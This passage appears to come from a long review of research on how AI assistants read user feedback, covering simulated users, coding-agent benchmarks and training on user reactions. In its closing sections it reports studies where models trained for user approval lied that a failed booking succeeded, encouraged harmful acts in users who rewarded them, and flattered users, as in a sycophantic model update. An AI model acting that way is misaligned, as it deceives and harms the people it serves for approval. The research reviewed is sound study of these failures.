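Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when they got a second chance. This doesn't show that they understood what was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, an assistant that reverses its answer whenever someone objects will correct every error, but it will also abandon every right answer. To distinguish understanding from automatic reversal, researchers need to challenge right and wrong answers in the same way and give credit only for handling both properly, as Chen and colleagues do with accepted and ignored proposals.

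The Arizona models are all old. The newer GPT-5.4-mini also gave up many right answers in Naveed and Fain's test, but far fewer when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, so some of this yielding is easy to prevent. However, the simulated user in that test was always wrong, so an assistant that never changed its mind would have looked ideal. GPT-5.4-mini is also a small model, and the strongest models of late 2026 may give up fewer right answers.

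Ignoring doubt would be a mistake too, because an objection is evidence. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time, and users question 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. The chance that a questioned answer is wrong is then

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.6$$

so the assistant has good reason to check its work. If users questioned right and wrong answers equally often, the chance would stay at 20%, and the objection would carry no information. An assistant can't usually know these rates, but it can consider whether the user is likely to know the subject and whether they have given a reason. "Are you sure the castle is open on Mondays?" calls for another look at the opening hours. "The sign on the gate says it's closed" is a much better reason to change the answer.

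Preferences are different, because the user is the authority on what they like. When Rosa complained about day two, the assistant was right to give way, but it changed the wrong thing because it hadn't understood the complaint.

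## Simulated users compared with real ones

Testing an assistant with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user. The split-instruction tests and the training of DiscoverLLM both used one. A simulator can repeat the same task with any number of assistants, but the results apply to people only if simulated users steer roughly as people do.

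Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They asked whether simulated users as a group behave in the same mix of ways as real users, not whether each message could pass for a human one, because a simulator can write natural messages and still play the same sort of person every time.

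### From conversations to shares

The comparison starts with 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, each with a summary of what the user wanted. A simulator receives the summary and pursues that goal in a new conversation with an assistant. It is told that users make typos and are lazy about typing, that it should spread information over several turns, and that it should stop once it reaches the goal.

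Next, a language model describes each user's behaviour, real or simulated, on six facets. Rosa's conversation about Lisbon shows what each one covers.

| Facet | What the description covers | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | How complete they are and how the user divides up the goal | Starts vague and narrows the task |
| Responses | How the user evaluates answers, whether they steer directly or indirectly, and whether they reshape the task incrementally | Builds on the castle, complains vaguely, then adds a constraint |
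| Context | What background the user gives, and when | Never explains why climbing is a problem |
| Communication style | Tone, length and politeness | Short and plain |
| DAMSL dialogue acts | What each message does, in a sentence | "No, the museum was fine" rejects a change |
| SGD dialogue acts | One or more labels per message from a list of 12 | "Perfect" is AFFIRM |

The model has to leave out the conversation's subject, so that two people who steer alike get similar descriptions whether they want a poem or a spreadsheet. The method then converts each full description into numbers (an *embedding*) and clusters similar ones, as Anthropic Insights does with its summaries. It sorts real and simulated users together into 500 clusters, and the researchers compare the share of each population in every cluster.

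Fifteen graduate students checked the clusters by reading sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picking the odd one out. They were right 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the clusters do group similar descriptions. But the students never saw the conversations, so the check can't show whether the descriptions were accurate. For example, the instructions for the "responses" facet list continuing as a form of implicit acceptance, so the model might describe Rosa as accepting the climbs when she had only ignored them.

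### Three measures of the gap

Let $P(c)$ be the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated users. Mehri and colleagues use three measures:

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad \text{backward KL} = \sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

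KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence and JS for Jensen–Shannon divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Here is an invented example with three clusters:

| Cluster | Real share | Simulated share | Part of forward KL | Part of backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse correction | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.26 | −0.15 |
| Silent continuation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| Warm thanks | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 1.08 |
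| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is high when the simulator leaves out what real users often do. Most of the 0.63 comes from silent continuation, which the simulator produces a quarter as often as people do. Backward KL is high when the simulator does what real users rarely do, and in this example warm thanks account for all of it. JS divergence reflects both errors. Here $M$ is 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35, and the JS divergence is about 0.16. It ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to about 0.69, when no cluster contains both real and simulated users.

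The published KL scores are hard to compare with this example. By the definitions above, JS can never exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL scores, but it does in every row of the main results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the three scores are 0.260, 0.256 and 0.246. The likely cause is smoothing, which adds a small constant to every cluster so that none is empty. If the researchers added their constant of 1/500 to the shares and not to the counts, smoothing would have pulled both populations halfway towards an even spread and shrunk the KL scores. Smoothing doesn't seem to have affected the JS scores.

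### How far simulators are from people

For a baseline, Mehri and colleagues compared the real conversations with other real conversations that had similar goals. These are some of the JS scores, where lower is closer to real users:

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
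| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained to simulate users) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to simulate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |

The baseline is about what chance would produce with samples of this size, so the method shows almost no difference between two groups of real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the models given only a prompt, but its writing score is still about two thirds of the maximum.

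UserLM-8b, a small model trained on the user's side of conversations, did best on writing. Its training data came from WildChat and overlaps with the test conversations, so its score may be inflated. It seems better at sounding like a user than at steering like one, although on writing it led in both. On coding, it came closer to real users' communication style than any prompted model (0.356, compared with 0.417 for the next best, where lower is closer), but on the "responses" facet, which covers steering, it scored 0.408, worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.279.

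More capable models don't reliably simulate users better. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama behaved more like real users than the 70-billion-parameter version. In a small writing experiment, a Qwen model scored 0.557 before its training as an assistant and 0.609 after. This was only one pair of models, but it makes sense that training a model to be helpful and thorough would make it worse at imitating a user who types a few words and leaves.

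Using several simulators has limited benefit because many of them behave alike. The JS divergence was below 0.10 in 30% of the comparisons between simulators, so testing an assistant against two of them can amount to running the same test twice. Randomly alternating between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the coding score only from 0.246 to 0.226.

Some of the gap comes from the assistants rather than the simulators. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a much newer model. A user whose code works the first time has less to correct and more reason to say thanks. The baseline doesn't account for this, because both groups of real users had the older assistants.

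### What simulated users add and leave out

To find out which behaviours caused the gap, Mehri and colleagues looked for terms distinctive of clusters with mostly real users, mostly simulated users or a balance of the two. They report this analysis for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding.

In coding, the simulated users rejected proposals, asked for alternatives and pointed out errors about as much as real users do. They sent fewer terse, businesslike messages and blunt orders, and included more enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and goodbyes.

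The list of missing terms also includes "did respond", "does respond" and "evaluation occurred". Because the analysis removed common words, probably including "not" and "no", these terms most likely come from descriptions of users who sent one message and did not respond again. Most conversations in Potts and Sudhof's WildChat sample were like this. A simulator that has to spread its information over several turns and stop only when it reaches its goal will seldom produce such a conversation. If this reading is right, the simulated users lack the behaviour of leaving without a reply, which is the hardest for assistants to interpret.

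The terms that the simulator added include "direct termination" and "immediately termination", which probably refer to the signal a simulator sends to end the conversation. Real users don't send such a signal, so it would widen the measured gap for a purely technical reason. The signal may also have helped a simple classifier tell real descriptions from simulated ones, which it did with at least 91% accuracy for every simulator.

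### Describing one person at a time

Simulated users are so alike partly because they are usually given only the goal. "Plan an easy three days in Lisbon" doesn't show that Rosa complains vaguely before she explains. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (October 2026), Mehri, Laban and colleagues tried also giving the simulator a description of how a particular person behaves.

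A language model reads a conversation and writes two short descriptions, one of the task and one of the user's habits. The simulator uses them to hold a new conversation, and a judge model compares the result with the original and explains what the descriptions missed. The first model then improves the descriptions. The researchers trained a small model, UserRepGen-4B, to write the improved descriptions directly.

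The judge's average faithfulness score on 700 test conversations rose from 3.41 out of 10 with the untrained model's descriptions to 4.95 with UserRepGen-4B's. Descriptions by GPT-5.5, a far larger model, scored 3.90. The better descriptions replaced general words such as "directive" with habits a simulator can copy, such as holding back some constraints and adding them later. They also covered how the user responds to answers, which earlier descriptions often left out.

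The mix of behaviour also came closer to the original. Adding the description of habits to UserRepGen-4B's task description lowered the JS divergence from 0.354 to 0.273. These scores aren't comparable with those from the first study. With only 700 conversations spread over 500 clusters, even two sets of real users would probably score above 0.1 by chance, and the October study gives no such baseline. Two of its seven datasets also consist of simulated conversations, so 200 of the 700 "original" users were simulators.

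Reproducing a conversation from a description of that same conversation is also rather easy, since the description can mention constraints that the user added at the end. A harder test took 147 people with at least two conversations each and used a description of their habits in one conversation to simulate another. This worked modestly better than using a stranger's habits, but much less well than using a description of the target conversation itself. Even a stranger's habits worked far better than none, apparently because they stop the simulator from behaving like an assistant. Much of the gain therefore comes from sounding like a person at all, rather than like the particular user. How someone steers may depend as much on the task as on who they are.

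### Replaying recorded coding sessions

Records of coding-agent sessions show what real users asked for and objected to as the work progressed. Resending those messages to a new agent doesn't work, because "don't commit that yet" makes no sense if the new agent has nothing to commit. Several benchmarks from 2026 use a simulator to adapt the user's messages, and they differ in how much they take from real sessions.

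Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, stay closest to the record. From 11,260 sessions, they built 109 tasks in which the simulator knows what the original user asked for and what prompted each message. It stays silent by default and sends a message only when the new agent's work calls for it. Besides checking the final code, they measure how much correcting the agent needed:

$$\text{User Correction} = N_{\text{correction}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{nudge}}$$

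The formula gives five nudges the same weight as one correction, because a nudge only hints that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with a User Correction of 1.38, and MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% with 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between success and User Correction was −0.92. Much of this correlation follows from the design, since the simulator objects when the work falls short and so corrects successful agents less.

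Four people compared pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. This is a good result for realism, but the simulator had an advantage because its instructions included the real user's later messages. The simulator conveyed only 71% to 74% of what the original users had asked for, perhaps partly because the new agent had sometimes already done the work.

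*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes its 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and only the user's manner from real sessions. The simulated user is based on SWE-chat's "expert nitpickers". It writes short messages, adds precise demands one at a time and can inspect the agent's files. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it received all the requirements at once and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

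The nitpicking explains only a small part of that fall, because both models had already dropped to 29.3% with a neutral simulated user who simply presented the requirements. In the one example of this that Raghavendra and colleagues print, the neutral user gives the full specification in the first message, so some of the loss may come from details the simulator leaves out when it retells the task. In an analysis of failed attempts, about 12% of the labels were for requirements the simulated user had failed to mention. Claude Opus 4.8 also solved fewer tasks when Opus 4.7 played the nitpicker (22.7%) than when GPT-5.5 did (30.7%). That difference is only six tasks and could be chance, but it is larger than the effect of changing the user's manner.

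*SWE-WhatIf* tries to capture why the user said something, so that the simulator can respond to situations that never came up in the recording. For each of 89 sessions, it lists what the user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what led them to raise or drop each request. If the real user objected to an early commit, the simulated user objects only when the new agent also commits early.

The paper tests this with two versions of the same agent. One is told to avoid everything the real user objected to, and the other is told to repeat it. With a realistic simulated user, the first should get better results with fewer messages. It won 66.3% of the comparisons with the new simulator, 55.6% with SWE-Together's and 50.6% with SWE-INTERACT's. A rate of 50% would mean that the user's objections made no difference. The error rates, which are the share of replays where an LLM annotator found at least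 one error of each kind, help explain these results.

| Simulator | Asks too early | Asks for extra work | Stays passive where the user stepped in | Leaves out a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals only | 77.5% | 64.0% | 1.7% | 18.5% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 53.4% | 70.2% | 3.4% | 23.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 12.9% | 44.9% | 96.1% | 35.4% |
| *SWE-WhatIf* | 33.1% | 52.2% | 5.6% | 21.3% |

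A simulator that sticks to the recorded messages has no suitable reply when the agent does something new, so it tells the agent to carry on. One that works from a list of goals reveals them too soon, so the agent doesn't have to work them out. In about half of its replays, even the simulator with the best overall results asked for work the real user never wanted.

Sixteen users of coding agents also read replays of their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them, and some found the simulated version of them too formal or too insistent. The simulator treats whatever users didn't object to as accepted, so it can't reproduce a user who was unhappy but said nothing.

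The kind of user being simulated can change which agent ranks first. In *SWE-WhatIf*, GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five models on the 26 tasks that began with a detailed request, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked third. On the 32 tasks with a brief opening, they swapped places. Each model attempted each task only once, so the rankings are uncertain, but the swap is a reason for simulators to match the mix of real users as well as the behavior of individual ones. *UserSWE* (2026) attempts this by using 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant to set how its simulated users open a session and move from one turn to the next.

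### What a good score can hide

Simulated users' politeness or talkativeness matters most if it changes the results, which can be tested by giving people and simulators the same tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulators gave more of their information at the start and were more cooperative. After an agent's mistake, they tended to change course quietly where people would push back. Agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators rated the conversations more generously.

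The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 and humanlm-opinion 46.9, although both had done well on WildChat coding or writing, so a simulator that resembles people in one setting may not do so in another. The people in this study were playing a customer from written instructions, and someone with a real flight to change might be less patient.

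Simulated users can also give roughly the right average success rate while overestimating it for some groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent succeeded half the time on average with simulated users. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45.2% of the time. The rate was almost the same as the simulated one for speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) but more than ten points below it for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants, although some of that difference is to be expected because the researchers had selected those tasks for their bad simulated results.

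A high score against a polite simulated user is decent evidence that an assistant can do the work once a cooperative user has explained it, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise a curt reply as a complaint or find out what is wrong before the user gives up.

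## Models trained on how users react

When Rosa writes "I meant the climb", she tells the assistant something that would have improved its earlier plans. If reactions like hers contain information about unstated goals, a model trained on many of them should give better first answers. Researchers have tested this by training models on whether users seemed pleased, on what they said was wrong and, more rarely, on what they did next.

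### Early attempts

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2024) used public conversations with BlenderBot, a social chatbot, to train a classifier that predicts how a person would react to a reply. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidates for each reply, and the classifier picked the one with the best predicted reaction. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 labelled the tone.

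| Reaction the classifier looked for | Lead over the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of five words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

The lead is the share of comparisons the new version won minus the share it lost. Trying to keep people talking didn't improve the replies and seems to have made them more provocative. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version, so the rise in unfriendliness could be chance. The halving of controversial replies is less likely to be chance. However, Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

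Shi and colleagues used the content of users' complaints to train models. For each dissatisfied message found in WildChat, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted, such as shorter answers. It then redid the earlier request with that summary as an instruction, plus a reminder to be safe. Pairing each new answer with the disappointing one produced 20,281 *preference pairs*. The researchers trained three small models to imitate the preferred answers, and then used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

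The win rate of one of these models, Phi 3, on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. But it also reached 32.5% when trained on pairs that involved no user feedback, in which GPT-4o wrote two answers to a standard prompt and chose the better one. Most of the gain therefore probably came from imitating GPT-4o. Qwen 2 scored slightly higher with the pairs that involved no user feedback (40.6% against 39.4%). When Qwen 2 wrote its own answers for both kinds of pair, it scored higher with the pairs based on user feedback (42.6% against 38.3%).

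### Rewriting the answer with the complaint in view

Liu and colleagues tested more directly what the complaint adds. They took requests whose original answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one twice. The *fresh* answer was based on the request alone, and the *complaint-informed* answer was based on the request, the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to produce one kind of answer or the other from the request alone. In Rosa's case, a model trained on complaint-informed answers would learn to answer a request for three days in Lisbon with a plan that has few climbs.

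Each training set had 20,000 conversations. The researchers tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 longer, more complex requests from real users in WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers.

| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, fresh | MT-Bench, informed | WildBench, fresh | WildBench, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
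| Mistral, LMSYS-Chat-1M | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on complaint-informed answers worked better in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons but worse in all four on WildBench, where it even left Vicuna below its original score of 26.0. Mistral started at −19.0 and improved a great deal with either kind of answer, because it had so much to learn from a stronger model.

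Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. Or a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow WildBench requests less closely, since those requests tend to be clear and complete. The second explanation fits the method better, because the training rewards the model for adding things the user didn't request.

They also tried using only whether feedback was positive or negative, with a method called KTO that makes answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. Vicuna's MT-Bench score hardly changed, and its WildBench score fell to between 21 and 24. Mistral improved on MT-Bench, but on WildBench it improved only with the WildChat data. These results fit the earlier finding that users often praised a model for going along with improper requests.

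### Noise, or one person's wish

One comparison shows why complaint-informed answers can make poor training material. Liu and colleagues used a *reward model*, a model trained to score answers roughly as people would, to choose between the two kinds of answer on the LMSYS-Chat-1M data. The model chose the complaint-informed answer in 19% of cases when given only the original request, and in 48% when also given the complaint.

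The rise of 29 points suggests that the complaints contained wishes that were missing from the first request. A three-day plan for Lisbon with trams, taxis and hardly any hills looks odd given only the first request, but Rosa's complaint explains it. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o often didn't favour the answers written to suit the user until they gave it the user's preferences as a checklist.

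The answer that used the complaint won only 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, far less than it should have if complaints were a reliable guide. Some messages were probably not complaints, since the automatic labels were often wrong. The method may also have lowered the rate. GPT-4o-mini was given the old answer when it wrote the complaint-informed one, so it may have patched a weak draft when it should have started again. The reward model was given the complaint without the answer that had provoked it, which makes a message like "shorter, please" hard to apply. Testing an answer written from only the request and the complaint would help separate these causes.

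A model trained on complaints can learn the wrong behavior even when the complaints are accurate, because satisfied users may say nothing. Suppose 100 people ask for a three-day Lisbon itinerary, and 70 want a packed plan while 30 want a gentle one. If everyone gets the packed plan, the 30 complain and the 70 leave without comment, so the model learns to give everyone the gentle plan. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias in their data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that only about half of negative feedback holds for everyone who might ask the same question, which suggests that the problem is widespread.

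If many complaints express personal wishes, they should be most useful when the model has information about the person asking. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* tests this. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote its own unsatisfactory answers, either with the user's feedback or from scratch, and was then trained on the results. During training, it was also given a description of each user drawn from their past conversations. The first three rows give win rates against ChatGPT's original answers, as judged by another model.

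| Test | Trained on rewrites from scratch | Trained on rewrites using feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, with a description of the user | 54.6 | 62.5 |
| Personalisation, with only the conversation | 52.5 | 54.6 |
| Following instructions, with only the conversation | 41.3 | 45.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, no particular user | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard, no particular user | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Feedback helped most when the model had a description of the user, and made almost no difference on benchmarks with no particular user. This supports the idea that much of what a model learns from a complaint is about the person who made it. The model also got better at following instructions, which shows that some of what it learns is more general.

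Filtering out noise also mattered. A reward model discarded rewrites that scored worse than the original, and another filter removed low-quality examples. Training on feedback raised scores by roughly 18 to 23 points with this filtering, compared with about 3 without it. Variety among users also helped. A model trained on feedback from 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of feedback from ten.

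Feedback on mathematical errors doesn't depend on personal wishes, because a wrong step is wrong for everyone. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed to the faulty step in 10,000 incorrect solutions without saying how to fix it. Training Llama on solutions rewritten using these hints raised its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The hints were unusually reliable because they came from human checks of each step, and the experiment included no comparison with solutions rewritten without them.

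### Learning from hindsight

Most of these methods need a way to detect complaints and a way to write or score new answers. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither. It relies on a model's ability, in many cases, to identify what was wrong with its answer when given the user's next message.

Call the conversation so far $x$, the assistant's answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$. The model calculates how likely it was to write each *token* (a word or part of a word) of its answer. It then repeats the calculation with $o$ added to the prompt as a message from the future. The training signal for token $i$ is the change:

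$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a token, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. To use invented numbers, if the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05 and raises that of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.9, the signal for "water" is $\ln 0.1$, or about −2.3, and the signal for "YES" is about +0.12. Training makes tokens with positive signals more likely and those with negative signals less likely.

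On average, this is equivalent to moving the model towards its own hindsight version by reducing

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

where KL is the divergence used earlier to compare simulated and real users, and $\bar{\pi}$ is the hindsight version, held fixed during each update. The user's message is no longer there when the model answers the next person, so the model has to behave as if it had expected the complaint.

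Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for the user feedback they contained, and separately on 14,000 chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
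| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the training used no labels, and even random conversations did little harm. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. Imitation can't explain that rise, because training the same model to copy the logged answers, which came from old GPT models, halved its AlpacaEval 2 score to 18.9. The two Olmo models mostly improved only slightly, perhaps because a model can learn from a complaint only as far as it can already interpret it.

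None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a model has become better at inferring what people leave out. The method can also apply one user's preferences to everyone. When a user asks for a more formal email, words like "Hey" get strongly negative signals. This is useful if the model only writes for that user, but a shared model would also become slightly more formal with people who liked "Hey".

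Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted models to one simulated user at a time. For a user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. When they reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This is the most natural use of the method, since the person who complains also benefits. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the results, and the simulated user had fixed tastes and always replied. Real people may express their preferences less consistently.

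Failures that users don't mention remain a problem. In examples where the user changed the subject, the signals were close to zero, which keeps irrelevant messages from affecting the model but also prevents it from learning from these failures. Some signals were slightly positive, as if changing the subject were mild approval.

### When approval becomes the goal

Another approach is to train a reward model on users' reactions and then use its scores to train an assistant. *WildReward* did this with about 186,000 reactions from WildChat. Training with these scores raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. A reward model trained in the usual way, on pairs of answers ranked by preference, raised it to 60.4.

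Without corrections, the same data would have trained the reward model to penalize justified refusals, because people complain when an assistant refuses a harmful request. The researchers corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3% of the total. The smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal was 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. However, the corrections also lowered accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

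*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tested approval as a training reward by comparing three versions of a chatbot with real users, on at least a million prompts each. Versions trained with more weight on predicted "Love" reactions received more of them. But the version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a goodbye.

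Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and only the assistant could see the error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for it.

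The model also learned to treat users differently based on clues in their backgrounds, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful advice, it gave harmful advice to them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An average over all users would hardly show the problem, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed it.

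The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

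The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how many real people would. The models were also small and are now old. But the experiments show that a model can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit such people if they exist.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

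The ratings were therefore one suspected cause among several. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, without a specific test for flattery. The company has said that it will add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch. Naveed and Fain's study of flattering assistants suggests that a trial based on users' approval could easily miss the problem again.

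### Thanks for a failure

Users can also approve bad work by accident. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small agent that handled 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop and trained each night on the attempts a judge accepted. When the judge knew the true outcome, the agent's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the agent judged its own work without hearing from the user, it averaged 55 after a week and 27 after two.

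Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. This judge treated messages like "thank you so much for trying", from shoppers who were giving up, as praise. In three of five runs, the agent trained on one to three of these failures on the first night and almost stopped buying anything. A later version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and its error rate on give-ups and polite complaints fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. Four of the five runs with this version scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they trained on were failures. They had trained on only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the agent whose judge had access to the outcome, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether that caused the decline.

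Reading users' reactions correctly wasn't enough when users couldn't check the work. In a customer service test, simulated customers couldn't see the company's database, so they often sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed. In about 80% of the conversations the judge accepted as lessons, the agent had failed.

These agents were tiny and learned little in the shop beyond completing a purchase, so a few bad lessons may do much less damage to a larger model. But a larger model wouldn't remove the second problem, because however well it reads a message, it can't recover something the writer didn't know. Kongsilp had also designed the shoppers.

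### Polarity, content and later behaviour

Whether a user reacts positively or negatively is the easiest signal to collect, but it contains the least information. A user who writes "wrong" hasn't said which part of the answer to change, and "thanks" may refer to the effort, the tone or the result. A model trained to earn approval can also get more of it without doing better work, as one did in Williams and colleagues' booking test.

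The content of a user's reaction gives more detail about what to change, and a request for a shorter plan is less likely to teach the model to flatter the user. It is harder to decide how widely to apply the lesson. A correction to a faulty line of code should apply for everyone, while Rosa's dislike of climbing should affect only her own plans, or those of people who have given similar hints. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't tell honest feedback from a deliberate attempt to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, though they suggest that principles in the hindsight prompt might help.

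A user's later behaviour can show that their first reaction was mistaken. A traveller who thanks the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist will complain at the airport, and a shopper who politely accepts the wrong shoes may return them. Kongsilp proposes training agents to predict what users do later, including purchases, edits, repeated requests and cancellations, but hasn't tested the idea.

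User behaviour also needs interpretation. When Pang and colleagues selected their chatbot's replies to keep people in the conversation, the chatbot became more controversial. Developers who let a coding agent write nearly everything kept more of its code, but that code introduced more security flaws. A customer returning a pair of shoes is better evidence, because returning them takes effort and the customer has seen the product, but the return comes days later and the reason may have nothing to do with the assistant. The return also doesn't show what the customer wanted instead, so the assistant would still have to learn that from what the customer says or by asking.
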